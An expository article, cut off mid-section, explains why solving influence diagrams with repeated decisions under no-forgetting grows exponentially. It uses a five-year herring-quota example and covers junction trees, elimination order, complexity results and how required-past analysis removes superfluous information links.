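# Influence diagrams with repeated decisions: why exact solution grows exponentially, and what information blocking gives up

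## Influence diagrams and the assumption that nothing is forgotten

An influence diagram is a directed graph that represents a decision problem under uncertainty. Its nodes stand for uncertain quantities, choices, and the value of the outcomes. Its arrows show which quantities influence which, and what the decision maker will know when making each choice. Given the probabilities and the utilities (numbers measuring how good each outcome is), a computer can work out which choices give the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) mentions a large influence diagram, IctNeo, that models the management of jaundice in newborns for a public hospital in Madrid.

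The first influence diagrams came out of intelligence work. According to Bielza and colleagues, the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflict in the Persian Gulf in 1973 for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to see whether the region deserved more intelligence resources. Ronald Howard's co-author Miller devised the graphical convention, and Howard named it. Howard and James Matheson wrote the founding paper as a technical report in 1981. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that copies were hard to find until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed the paper in 2005 as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*.

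The older tool, the decision tree, represents every possible sequence of observations and choices as a separate path from root to leaf, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. An influence diagram has one node per variable, however many values the variable can take. This makes a problem more compact to draw and specify, but not always easier to solve. Repeated decisions show this limit most clearly.

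### Five years of fishing quotas

Jensen and Nielsen's textbook *Bayesian Networks and Decision Graphs* (2007) gives an example of a repeated decision. Every year the European Union negotiates how much of each kind of fish boats may take from the North Sea. The simplified problem considers only herring. In year i, nobody observes the true volume of fish in the sea, V_i, but a test gives a reading T_i of it. After seeing the reading, the EU sets the quota FV_i. The stock and the quota together determine the year's utility U_i, and they also influence next year's stock. That influence is probabilistic, partly because boats do not catch exactly what the quota allows. The model covers five years, and every stock, test and quota has ten possible states.

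| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from | Numbers to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock V_i | chance | last year's stock and last year's quota | 1,000 a year (10 in year one) |
| Test T_i | chance | this year's stock | 100 a year |
| Quota FV_i | decision | this year's test | none |
| Utility U_i | utility | this year's stock and quota | 100 a year |

Chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals, represent the uncertain quantities. Each has a conditional probability table, which gives a probability distribution over the node's states for every combination of states of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The stock in year two has two parents with ten states each, so its table contains 100 distributions over ten states. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, have a number for each combination of their parents' states, and the total utility is the sum U1 + … + U5. The whole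 five-year problem takes 5,010 numbers to specify.

Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, carry no numbers. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means the decision maker knows the value at its tail when she makes the decision. The arrow from T1 to FV1 means only that the EU knows the test result when it chooses the quota, and the absence of an arrow from V1 to FV1 means that it does not know the true stock. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter warns against the common habit of reading such arrows as showing what the decision "depends upon". A good quota depends on everything in the model, including how fast herring breed.

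The formal definition adds a few structural conditions. The graph has no directed cycles, utility nodes have no children, chance and decision nodes have finitely many states, and some directed path passes through all the decisions. In the fishing model that path runs from FV1 to V2, to T2, to FV2 and so on. The path fixes the order of the decisions, and the information links then sort the chance variables by when they come to light:

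T1, FV1, T2, FV2, T3, FV3, T4, FV4, T5, FV5, and last V1 to V5.

The stocks come at the end because the decision maker never observes them, or at any rate not in time to use them.

### Policies, strategies and expected utility

An information scenario is one combination of values of everything the decision maker knows when she takes a decision. A policy for that decision assigns a choice to every information scenario, and its domain is the set of variables it depends on. For the first quota, the domain is T1 alone, so a policy is a list of ten quotas, one for each possible test result. A strategy consists of one policy per decision. It is a complete plan, fixed before the first test result comes in.

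Given a strategy Δ, the diagram determines the probability of every complete course of events o, meaning one value for each stock, test and quota over the five years. It is the product of the relevant entries in the probability tables if the quotas in o are the ones Δ prescribes, and zero otherwise. The expected utility of the strategy is then

EU(Δ) = Σ_o U(o) · P(o | Δ),

and the maximum expected utility is the largest value that any strategy attains. To solve an influence diagram is to find a strategy that attains it. Trying them all is hopeless even here, since the first decision alone has ten options in each of ten scenarios and therefore ten billion possible policies.

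### Reading independence off the graph

Much of what follows depends on which parts of the past give the decision maker information she does not already have. A criterion called d-separation often determines this from the arrows alone, without any numerical values.

Shachter's example is a guest who starts sneezing at a friend's house. She may have a cold, or the friend may have a cat, to which she is allergic. A cat would also explain the scratches on the furniture. The arrows run from Cold to Sneezing, from Cat to Cat Allergy to Sneezing, and from Cat to Scratched Furniture. To decide whether one variable carries information about another, trace every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and ask whether each path is open:

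- Where the arrows run straight through a variable, or fan out from it to both sides, the path is open until someone observes that variable. Scratches suggest a cat, and a cat suggests an allergy. Once the guest has seen the cat, the scratches have nothing to add.
- Where two arrows meet head to head, as at Sneezing, the path is closed until someone observes that variable or one of its descendants. Before the guest sneezes, scratched furniture tells her nothing about whether she has a cold. After she sneezes it does, because a cat would account for the sneeze and make a cold less likely.

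If every path between X and Y is closed given the observations Z, then Z d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given Z whatever probabilities the tables contain. Variables joined by an open path can also be independent, because an open path means only that some tables would make them dependent. In another of Shachter's examples, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, but seeing only one coin doesn't change her probability of winning.

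In an influence diagram, the procedure must leave out the utility nodes and the arrows into decision nodes, as Jensen and Nielsen's textbook states, because those arrows concern only what the decision maker knows. As a result, a decision never changes the probability of anything observed before it.

When the EU sets the second fishing quota, it knows T1, FV1 and T2, and it cares about V2. Last year's test still matters, even given this year's, because the path from T1 back to V1 and forward to V2 fans out from V1, which nobody has observed, so the path is open. A poor reading last year is still a reason to think the stock is low this year, even after a good reading now. The same path continues from V2 through V3 and V4 to V5, so the first year's test also bears on the fifth year's quota. The textbook classes the model as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a state changes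 from step to step under the influence of actions and the decision maker sees it only through imperfect observations. In such problems, the entire past is in general relevant to every decision.

### Why the default is to remember everything

The diagram has an arrow from T2 to FV2 but none from T1 to FV2, although the EU still remembers the first year's test result in the second year. Under the no-forgetting assumption, the decision maker remembers every earlier observation and decision, and the arrows that would show this are left out as redundant. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) gives the exact condition: for any two decisions, the earlier decision and all its parents are among the parents of the later one. Shachter credits the condition to Howard and Matheson.

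Game theorists call this assumption perfect recall, a term Harold Kuhn introduced in 1953 for games in which each player remembers everything he knew at his earlier moves and everything he chose. A player can have perfect recall without perfect information, as the EU does in the fishing model, where it never observes the fish stock directly.

The main argument for the assumption is that free information cannot lower the best achievable expected utility. Suppose a decision d will follow a possible observation t, and write a(d, t) for the probability of t times the expected utility of d given t. A decision maker who sees t can pick a separate d for each t. One who does not see t must settle on a single d for all of them. The claim is therefore

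max_d Σ_t a(d, t) ≤ Σ_t max_d a(d, t),

and it holds because, whichever single d she settles on, each term a(d, t) is at most the best available term for that t.

The textbook's example is a farmer with fifty cows. One cow's milk is infected with probability 0.0007. If he pours it in with the milk of the other 49, he earns $100 if it is clean and nothing if it is infected. If he throws it away, he earns $98. Without a test he pours, and his expected earnings are $99.93. Suppose he also has a free test that is wrong 1% of the time, whether the milk is infected or clean. After a negative result he still pours. After a positive result the milk is still clean with probability 0.935, but pouring is worth only $93.50, so he throws it away. The test raises his expected earnings to $99.98. If neither result could change his decision, the test would be worth nothing, but free information can't lower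 his expected earnings.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history of the argument. Its best-known statement is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, but Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931, and Frank Ramsey left another in an unpublished note. The result requires that the observation cost nothing and that making it not change the facts on which the payoff depends.

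Remembering past information cannot lower the maximum expected utility. Someone who remembers T1 when setting FV2 can follow every policy open to someone who has forgotten it, by not letting the quota vary with T1, and can also follow policies that do use T1. The maximum expected utility under no-forgetting is therefore an upper bound for the same problem with any part of the past removed, and the natural baseline for measuring the loss.

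Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, call no-forgetting a restrictive assumption of the early algorithms, and they use the term "influence diagram" for models with and without it. The assumption is restrictive when a decision passes between people who cannot share all they know. It seems harmless for the fishing quota, since a public body can keep its own test results and quotas on file. The difficulty there is computational. Neither the diagram nor the theorem about free information accounts for the computation needed to find a policy or the memory needed to store it.

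### Solving from the last decision back

To choose well now, a decision maker has to predict what she will do later, which will depend on what she learns in between. She can do this by working out the last decision first. Suppose the farmer's test costs six cents and he must decide whether to buy it before he decides what to do with the milk. He starts with the milk decision. He will pour the milk if the result is negative or he has no result, and throw it away if the result is positive. Given those choices, buying the test is worth $99.98 less six cents, or about $99.92, and not buying it is worth $99.93, so he does not buy it.

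The fishing model works the same way, with more steps. The algorithm starts with FV5. For each information scenario, a full record of five tests and four quotas, it computes the probability distribution of the stock V5 given that record. It then averages U5 over that distribution for each of the ten possible quotas and selects the quota with the highest average. The selected quotas, one for each scenario, form an optimal policy for FV5.

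FV5 then becomes a chance node. In this substitution, described in the survey *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013), the policy becomes a conditional probability table that gives probability one to the prescribed quota and zero to the rest. The last year now contains no choices, so FV4 is the last decision. For each record up to the fourth test and each candidate quota, the model yields a forecast of next year's stock, next year's test and, through the policy just found, next year's quota. The best choice maximises the expected sum of U4 and U5, since nothing done in year four can affect the utilities of the first three years. FV4 then becomes a chance node, and the process repeats back to FV1, whose policy is the list of ten quotas that the EU can use straight away.

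Under no-forgetting, each information scenario for FV5 contains all the earlier quotas, so the distribution of V5 given that scenario is the same whichever policies produced those quotas. The solver can therefore compute the fifth policy before the other four. If the EU had forgotten last year's quota, it would have to infer it from the policy it had been following, and the best fifth policy would then depend on the fourth, which the solver has not yet computed.

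The solver needs the complete fifth-year policy to find the first-year policy. When the fifth year arrives, the EU has only one record, which it can enter into the diagram to find the best quota for that record alone. In year one, however, the solver must find the best fifth-year quota for each of the billion records that might arise. In their survey, Jensen and Nielsen call this "the curse of knowing that you shall not forget".

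## How tables and cliques grow with each repeated decision

When the EU sets the quota in year i, it knows i test results and the i − 1 earlier quotas. If each of these 2i − 1 variables has k states, there are k^(2i−1) information scenarios. Each extra year adds one test and one quota, which multiplies the number of scenarios by k², or 100 in the fishing model.

| Year | Tests and quotas on record | Information scenarios | Fifth-year records still possible once this year's record is in |
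|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 7 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

A complete strategy specifies a quota for each of 1,010,101,010 scenarios, 99% of which are in the last year. With ten quotas to choose from in each scenario, there are 10^1,010,101,010 possible strategies. Solving backward from the last decision avoids comparing whole strategies, because it chooses the best of the ten quotas separately for each scenario. The work is then roughly proportional to the number of scenarios, which still grows exponentially with the number of years.

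Cruder measurements delay the growth. With five states per variable instead of ten, the fifth quota has just under two million scenarios, and with two states it has 512. But even with two states, the twentieth decision has 2^39 scenarios, about 550 billion. Extra observations speed up the growth. With m observations before each decision, the exponent for decision i is (m + 1)i − 1. In an example from Jensen and Nielsen's survey, with two ten-state observations before each decision, the fourth decision has 10^11 scenarios.

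A solver can leave out any recorded variables that make no difference to the decision. According to *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013), the policy's domain may still grow exponentially in the number of variables that remain. In the fishing model, the solver cannot leave any out, because every past test and quota is relevant to the present stock.

### Easy on the day, hard in advance

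When the EU has to set the fifth quota, it has only one record, so finding the quota takes about 550 multiplications. The computer starts with the ten probabilities for V1 and multiplies each by the probability of the first test result. It then uses the stock table for the first quota to carry the results forward, which takes 100 multiplications. It repeats these steps until it has ten numbers proportional to the probabilities of the ten possible values of V5. Another 100 multiplications give the expected utilities of all the quotas. Nobody has to store a policy table, because the computer can work out any entry from the diagram when it is needed.

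The first quota is the hardest to compute because it depends on the later policies. Knowing the first test result, T1, when the quota is set helps very little, because T1 fixes only one of the nine variables in the fifth-year record and leaves 100 million combinations of the other eight, as the last column of the table shows. Each further year fixes two more variables.

The curse that Jensen and Nielsen describe can arise with only two decisions. Jensen (2008), in *Approximate representation of optimal strategies from influence diagrams*, distinguishes the solution phase, when there may be plenty of time, from the moment of use, when there may be very little. The slides for the talk (Jensen, 2008) include a diagram in which two observations, X1 and X2, come before the first decision, and twenty more, all bearing on one hidden variable, come before the second. For the second decision, the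 diagram itself represents the policy efficiently, since the computer enters the twenty results and reads off the answer. For the first decision, the solver needs the probability of every combination of the twenty results, given X1, X2 and the choice under consideration. If each observation had only two possible results, there would be 1,048,576 combinations for each setting of X1, X2 and that choice.

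### Sums and maxima in alternation

The backward procedure fits into one formula. For the fishing model, the maximum expected utility is

MEU = Σ_T1 max_FV1 Σ_T2 max_FV2 Σ_T3 max_FV3 Σ_T4 max_FV4 Σ_T5 max_FV5 Σ_V1…V5 P · (U1 + U2 + U3 + U4 + U5),

where P is the product of all the probability tables in the diagram:

P = P(V1) · P(T1 | V1) · P(V2 | V1, FV1) · P(T2 | V2) · … · P(V5 | V4, FV4) · P(T5 | V5).

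The formula works from right to left. The innermost sum averages over the stocks, which the EU never sees. The maximum over FV5 then picks the best fifth quota for each record, which becomes the policy's entry for that record. The sum over T5 averages over the fifth test result, which the EU doesn't yet know when it sets the fourth quota. The maximum over FV4 comes next, and so on out to the first test. Jensen and Nielsen prove in their textbook that every influence diagram with no-forgetting follows the same pattern, in which a sum over the variables revealed between two decisions alternates with a maximum over the next decision.

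To find the best fifth quota for a given record, the formula uses the joint probability of each stock and the record instead of the probability of the stock given the record. The joint probability is the conditional one multiplied by the probability of the record, which is the same for all ten quotas because a decision cannot change the probability of anything observed before it. Multiplying all ten expected utilities by the same positive number leaves the best quota unchanged. The outer sums also need this factor to average over the records.

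Swapping two neighbouring sums, or two neighbouring maxima, doesn't change the result, but swapping a sum with a maximum can. The farmer with fifty cows never sees whether the milk is infected, but he sees a test result before he decides. The correct formula therefore sums over the infection first, then takes the maximum over his decision, and then sums over the test result, which gives $99.98. Moving the maximum outside both sums gives $99.93, the value if he decides without seeing the test result. Moving it inside both sums gives just under $100, the value if he could see the infection itself. Each calculation is correct, but for a different decision problem, because the position of each maximum among the sums represents what the decision maker knows. A solver that moves a maximum past a sum for convenience therefore changes the information links.

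### Removing variables in reverse order of time

Taken literally, the formula asks for a table over all fifteen variables with 10^15 entries. The diagram itself takes only 5,010 numbers to specify, and a solver can exploit that by removing one variable at a time. A table that doesn't mention a variable can stay outside the sum over that variable. To remove V1, the solver needs only the tables in which V1 appears:

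φ(T1, FV1, V2) = Σ_V1 P(V1) · P(T1 | V1) · P(V2 | V1, FV1)

ψ(T1, FV1, V2) = Σ_V1 P(V1) · P(T1 | V1) · P(V2 | V1, FV1) · U1(V1, FV1)

The table φ gives the joint probability of the first test result and next year's stock under each quota. Dividing ψ by φ gives the expected first-year utility given the test result, next year's stock and the quota. Next year's stock belongs in that estimate because a large stock next year is evidence that this year's was large too. The solver puts φ back among the probability tables and ψ/φ among the utility tables, which completes the removal of V1. It removes a decision in the same way, but takes a maximum instead of a sum.

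The cost of each removal depends on how many variables the solver must handle together. Here there are four, V1 and the three in the resulting tables, which makes 10^4 combinations. A graph without arrows keeps track of this for the whole calculation, and building it takes three steps:

1. Delete the information links, join every two variables that have a child in common (a shared utility node counts), then delete the utility nodes and the arrowheads. The result is the moral graph, in which all the variables of any one table are neighbours of each other.
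2. Remove the variables one by one. Before removing a variable, join all its neighbours to each other, since they now share a table. The variable and its neighbours at that moment form the group that the solver must handle together.
3. Add the new links to the moral graph. The graph is now triangulated, which means that the same order of removal would add no further links. Its cliques are the largest groups of variables that are all neighbours of each other.

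For a network without decisions, the solver may remove variables in any order, because all the operations are sums. The order strongly affects clique size, and finding the best one is NP-hard by every reasonable measure of "best", as Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (1994) note in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*. An influence diagram allows less choice because the solver must follow a strong elimination order. It first removes the variables that nobody observes before the last decision, then the last decision, then the variables observed just before it, and so on back to the start. The solver can still choose the order of variables observed between the same two decisions, and of two consecutive decisions with no observation between them, as Madsen and Jensen (1999) explain in *Lazy Evaluation of Symmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*.

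Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer then arrange the cliques as a strong junction tree. In any junction tree, if two cliques share a variable, every clique on the path between them also contains it. A strong junction tree also has a root clique, and the other cliques pass their results towards it. When a clique passes its results to the neighbour nearer the root, the variables the two share must be able to come earlier in time than the variables the clique removes. The solver can then do its sums and maxima one clique at a time and still respect the order of the formula. The computation needed to pass results between two cliques is proportional to the sizes of their tables. Their method became the basis for solving influence diagrams in the program Hugin.

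Several decisions in a row do not always produce large cliques. One example has four decisions and sixteen variables, one more than the fishing model, and its largest clique has five variables. At the last decision, the decision maker has seven earlier observations and decisions to remember, but only two of them share a clique with that decision. If every variable had ten states, the policy for that decision would need 100 scenarios instead of ten million, with no loss.

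### The cliques of the fishing model

The moral graph of the fishing model is a chain of stocks. Each stock V_i is linked to the stocks before and after it, its own test, its own quota, and the previous year's quota. No test or quota is linked to a test or quota from another year.

Since the EU never observes the stocks, all five must be removed before any quota. Removing V1 joins T1, FV1 and V2 to each other. V2 then has T1 as a new neighbour, in addition to FV1, T2, FV2 and V3, which were already its neighbours. Removing each stock links the next one to all of the removed stock's other neighbours.

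| Stock removed | Variables handled together | How many | Entries with ten states each |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | V1, V2, T1, FV1 | 4 | 10^4 |
| V2 | V2, V3, T1–T2, FV1–FV2 | 6 | 10^6 |
| V3 | V3, V4, T1–T3, FV1–FV3 | 8 | 10^8 |
| V4 | V4, V5, T1–T4, FV1–FV4 | 10 | 10^10 |
| V5 | V5, T1–T5, FV1–FV5 | 11 | 10^11 |

These five groups are the cliques, and the strong junction tree is a chain with the group of eleven as its root. Eliminating V5 leaves the ten tests and quotas, all neighbours of each other. The solver then takes the maximum over FV5, which leaves a table of a billion entries, sums over T5, takes the maximum over FV4, and so on. Each step shrinks the table by a factor of ten until a single number is left. For n years with k states per variable, the largest clique has 2n + 1 variables and its table has k^(2n+1) entries. In the five-year model that is 10^11 entries, or 800 gigabytes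 at eight bytes each, and a sixth year would raise the total to 80 terabytes.

Removing the stocks in a different order does not help. Going backwards from V5 to V1 gives groups of 5, 7, 9, 11 and 11 variables, which is slightly worse. Because the stocks form a connected chain, the last one removed is by then linked to all the neighbours of the other four. Its group therefore always contains the ten tests and quotas from all five years plus the stock itself. Finding the best order may be NP-hard in general, but here no order can make the largest group smaller than eleven.

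The hidden chain of stocks connects the observations. By Madsen and Jensen's exact test, an earlier variable ends up in the same clique as a decision if the moral graph has a path between them on which the solver removes every intermediate variable before the decision. The path from the first test to the fifth quota is T1, V1, V2, V3, V4, V5, FV5. Every variable between the two ends is a stock, and the solver removes all the stocks first. If the EU observed one of those stocks before setting the fifth quota, the solver would remove that stock after FV5, and the path would fail the test.

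If the solver could remove variables in any order, it could remove each test while it was attached only to its own stock, and would never handle more than three variables at once: two successive stocks and the quota between them. The moral graph is already triangulated, and its ten cliques have 4,600 entries in total. With the forced order, the five cliques have 110 billion. Treewidth is the size of the largest clique in the best possible triangulation, minus one. The fishing model has treewidth 2 however many years it covers, but the forced order gives a width of 10 for five years and adds 2 for each further year.

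Jensen's 2008 paper reports computed sizes for a diagram with three decisions, and they follow the same pattern. The decision maker makes three observations before each decision. Each decision and observation has five states, and each hidden variable has 25. The largest clique has 6.3 billion entries. Eleven variables are known before the third decision, and a table covering those, the decision itself and one hidden variable would have 6.1 billion entries. As in the fishing model, nearly all the computation comes from one clique that contains all the past observations and decisions and a single hidden variable.

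### How much a better algorithm can save

Several refinements reduce the memory needed. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer observe that a solver that computes only the maximum expected utility can discard a clique once it has passed on its results, so on a simple chain it never stores more than two neighbouring cliques at once. In the fishing model this saves less than a tenth of one percent, because the last two cliques account for almost all the memory. Madsen and Jensen's lazy evaluation saves more by keeping a clique's tables as separate factors and multiplying them only when removing a variable requires it. In the last clique of the fishing model, the probabilities do not involve FV5 and the fifth-year utility involves only V5 and FV5, so the solver never has to write out their product over eleven variables. The largest table it stores has ten variables and 10^10 entries, a tenth of the original,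 but this table still grows a hundredfold with each added year.

A solver can use almost no memory if it walks through the possible records one at a time, from the first year to the last, and adds up results as it backs out of each branch. It then stores only the current record with its stock probabilities and running totals, a few hundred numbers in all. But the five-year model still needs 10^11 multiplications, 100 for each of a billion fifth-year records. At ten billion multiplications a second, that takes ten seconds. A six-year model takes 17 minutes, a seven-year model 28 hours, an eight-year model about four months, a nine-year model 32 years and a ten-year model more than three thousand years.

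Most of that effort goes into records that will never occur. Under any fixed strategy, the tests determine the quotas, so the only records that can arise by the fifth year are the 100,000 sequences of five test results, each with the quotas that the strategy prescribes for it. The other 99.99% of the fifth policy's entries are for quotas the EU would not have set. The backward method still computes them because it solves the fifth year before finding the best earlier quotas.

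A method that could rule out bad quotas early would skip many of these records. *A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* lists branch-and-bound search as one way to solve an influence diagram that has been converted to a decision tree. The search works forwards and abandons a branch when an upper limit on its value falls below what another branch already guarantees. How many branches it skips depends on how tight those limits are. Even with perfect limits, it would have to follow the best quota through every sequence of test results, of which there are k^n over n years. In the fishing model, the work would then grow tenfold a year instead of a hundredfold, as long as the solver treats each sequence of test results as a separate case.

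### What is known about the difficulty in general

*A POMDP Approach to Influence Diagram Evaluation* also notes that influence diagrams are close to partially observable Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps. The standard hardness result for these processes comes from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, in which Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The record-by-record walk through the fishing model uses memory this way. A fast algorithm for a PSPACE-complete problem would yield a fast algorithm for everything in PSPACE, including all the NP-complete problems. Finding an optimal policy takes only polynomial time if the decision maker observes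 the state at every step, and is NP-complete if she observes nothing.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered whether unlimited computation in advance would help if each action then had to be chosen quickly using a modest amount of stored data. They showed that, under standard assumptions, no such scheme can carry out an optimal policy in general. So in the worst case, the policy tables can't be replaced by a short summary of an optimal policy that a computer could consult quickly.

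The theorem does not settle whether the herring model is hard to solve, because it covers problems in which the number of states grows with the number of steps, and the herring model always has ten stock levels. The evidence that this model is hard is the count of records and the clique of eleven variables. These limit methods that give each record its own entry, but they do not rule out methods that find a shorter description of the past.

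Inference is the calculation of probabilities in a network without decisions. Elimination does this in time exponential in the size of the largest clique, so it is fast when the treewidth is small. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard in general, which leaves open whether some other feature of the graph could make inference fast when the treewidth is large. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued that none could in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010). They showed that if an algorithm's running time on networks of large treewidth w had an exponent growing more slowly than w / log w, the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false. This hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions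 with three variables each, grows exponentially in n.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) time, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog and Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* on the blog Computational Complexity. The theorem of Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag still holds: fast inference at large treewidth would imply that the hypothesis is false. But because the hypothesis is now known to be false for another reason, the theorem no longer supports the claim that small treewidth is necessary. The refutation doesn't make inference at large treewidth fast either, because the theorem shows that fast inference would give fast 3-SAT, not the reverse. The new 3-SAT algorithm is also only slightly faster than exponential, since √log n is less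 than four even for a million variables.

The results that rest on P ≠ NP, or on the weaker assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, are unaffected, so the theorems of Cooper and of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis have the same implications as before. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where Fortnow says he expects the two to differ.

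A result from November 2026 gives a lower bound for inference that depends on no hypothesis, though only for one kind of algorithm. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a sum of products, one for each way of picking an entry from every row with no two in the same column. Anthropic proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute it, as Computational Complexity explained that month. A Bayesian network can express the permanent of a matrix whose rows are probability distributions. The network has n variables, and row i of the matrix is the distribution of variable i over the n columns. Each pair of variables has an observed variable that is true when their columns differ. The probability that all the observed variables are true is the permanent. So elimination, like any method that only adds and multiplies table entries in an order the graph determines, needs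 more than polynomially many steps on some networks. The proven growth is only a little faster than polynomial, far slower than the exponential growth the hypothesis would imply, and the bound isn't stated in terms of treewidth.

None of this affects the count for the fishing model, which has treewidth 2 and needs only a few hundred multiplications for inference on each record. The computation is large because every stock must be removed before any quota, and a faster inference algorithm would not change that order. Giving up no-forgetting removes the need for one clique that holds the whole past, but *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) proves that the resulting problem is NP-hard even when the treewidth is small and the number of states per variable is bounded.

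## When the past can be dropped at no cost

In the fishing model, the largest clique contains every test and every quota because each is relevant to the stock the EU is trying to manage. In other problems, a decision maker may remember ten things but need only two of them, so her policy table can leave out the other eight and still reach the maximum expected utility. The part of the known past that she needs is called the required past of the decision.

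More exactly, a past variable X lies outside the required past of a decision D if, given everything else on record and the choice made at D, X carries no information about any utility that D can still affect. Utilities that D cannot affect don't count. For example, the first year's test carries a good deal of information about the first year's utility, but the second year's quota cannot change that utility, so that information is irrelevant to the second choice.

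### Testing a link with d-separation

*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen 2013, first published in 2000) turns this definition into a test on the graph. The test first adds the arrows that no-forgetting leaves implicit, so that each decision has an arrow from every earlier decision and from everything known when it is made. An arrow from X to D is then superfluous if D and its other parents d-separate X from every utility node downstream of D. Paths are open or closed by the same rules as before, but the graph now keeps its utility nodes and information links. The information links matter because a later decision will respond to whatever its maker has seen, so a path through that decision can carry the effect of an observation to a utility.

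Suppose the farmer with fifty cows has two suspect cows. On Monday he tests the first cow's milk and decides whether to pour it in with the rest. On Tuesday he does the same for the second cow, whose health is unrelated to the first's. Before Monday's decision, the dairy announces the price it will pay on Tuesday. When he decides on Tuesday, he knows four things: Monday's test result, the price, Monday's choice and Tuesday's test result. If each has two possible values, his Tuesday policy has 16 information scenarios.

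Tuesday's decision can affect only Tuesday's earnings. Once he knows the price and Tuesday's test and has made Tuesday's choice, every path from Monday's test or Monday's choice to those earnings is closed. The arrows from Monday's test and Monday's choice into Tuesday's decision can therefore be removed, which leaves the price and Tuesday's test, with four scenarios. With the arrow from Monday's choice gone, Tuesday's earnings are no longer downstream of Monday's decision. The price bears only on Tuesday's earnings, so its arrow into Monday's decision can be removed too, and the Monday policy needs only Monday's test.

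The order of the two steps matters. If the farmer had examined Monday first, Tuesday's earnings would still have been downstream of Monday's choice, and the price would have looked relevant to that choice. Nilsson and Lauritzen therefore work from the last decision to the first. The whole procedure takes time proportional to the number of decisions times the size of the graph.

If both tests are on the same cow, and an infection tends to last overnight, Monday's test joins the required past of Tuesday's decision. A path now runs from Monday's test back to Monday's infection, then to Tuesday's infection and Tuesday's earnings, and no observation blocks it. The herring stock connects the years of the fishing model in the same way.

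### The reduced diagram

Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that removing superfluous arrows leaves the maximum expected utility unchanged, and that any optimal strategy for the fully reduced diagram is optimal for the original. The fully reduced diagram is also unique, and the arrows that remain into each decision show its required past.

Their method then solves the reduced diagram backward from the last decision, turning each solved decision into a chance node as before. But while it solves one decision, it gives every earlier one a placeholder policy that picks each option with equal probability.

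In these diagrams, the best policy for the last decision is the same whatever the earlier policies are, so using placeholders for the earlier policies doesn't affect the result. The placeholders also remove the restriction on elimination order that makes strong junction trees large. Each step optimizes only one decision and sums out every other variable, and the sums can be done in any order.

Their example has four decisions and four chance variables. The required past of the last decision omits two of the three earlier decisions, and that of the third omits the first. The largest clique has six variables in the strong junction tree and four in their tree. With ten states per variable, that would be 10,000 entries instead of a million, with no loss of expected utility. However, their method passes more results between cliques. A further rule for skipping unnecessary messages cuts the number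 of messages from twenty to ten on a four-decision diagram that Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer used.

None of this helps with herring, where every arrow into every quota survives the test and the largest clique keeps its eleven variables.

### When a surviving link can have value

D-separation guarantees that a removed arrow was worthless, but it doesn't establish whether a remaining arrow has value. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) answered that question for problems with several decisions in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. They wanted to analyze AI systems, where a researcher may know which quantities influence which without knowing the numbers.

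The value of information of X for D is the maximum expected utility with an arrow from X to D, minus the maximum without it. Their theorem states that this value is positive for some choice of probabilities and utilities if and only if the arrow remains in the fully reduced diagram. The theorem requires X to be a chance variable and the diagram to be soluble, which means that the decisions have an order in which the best policy for each one does not depend on the policies chosen before it. No-forgetting guarantees solubility, but some diagrams with forgetting are soluble too.

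Nilsson and Lauritzen had already proved one half of the theorem. The other half requires constructing, for every surviving arrow, probabilities and utilities that make the observation valuable. In the simplest case, X is a fair coin and the utility is 1 if D matches it and 0 otherwise, so seeing the coin raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1. Longer paths need a code in which X is required to decode several other observations, and paths through other decisions need several such codes at once.

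For the fishing model, the theorem implies that for any past test and any later quota, some set of probabilities and utilities makes the test worth remembering. It does not give the size of the benefit for any particular set, which may be negligible.

Past decisions are an exception. Van Merwijk and colleagues describe two decisions that jointly determine one utility. Under the graphical test, the first is required information for the second, but observing it doesn't raise the maximum expected utility, because the decision maker can fix the first choice in advance and plan the second around it. The same reasoning applies to the quotas, because an EU that kept only its test results could work out its past quotas from its strategy. Its fifth policy would then cover 100,000 scenarios instead of a billion, and the maximum expected utility would be the same.

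Without the quotas on record, the table is much smaller, but the diagram is no longer soluble. The solver cannot start from the last year, so it has no simple way to fill the table.

### If the EU could see the fish

Most of the trouble comes from one missing arrow. Suppose the EU observed the true stock V_i each year before setting the quota.

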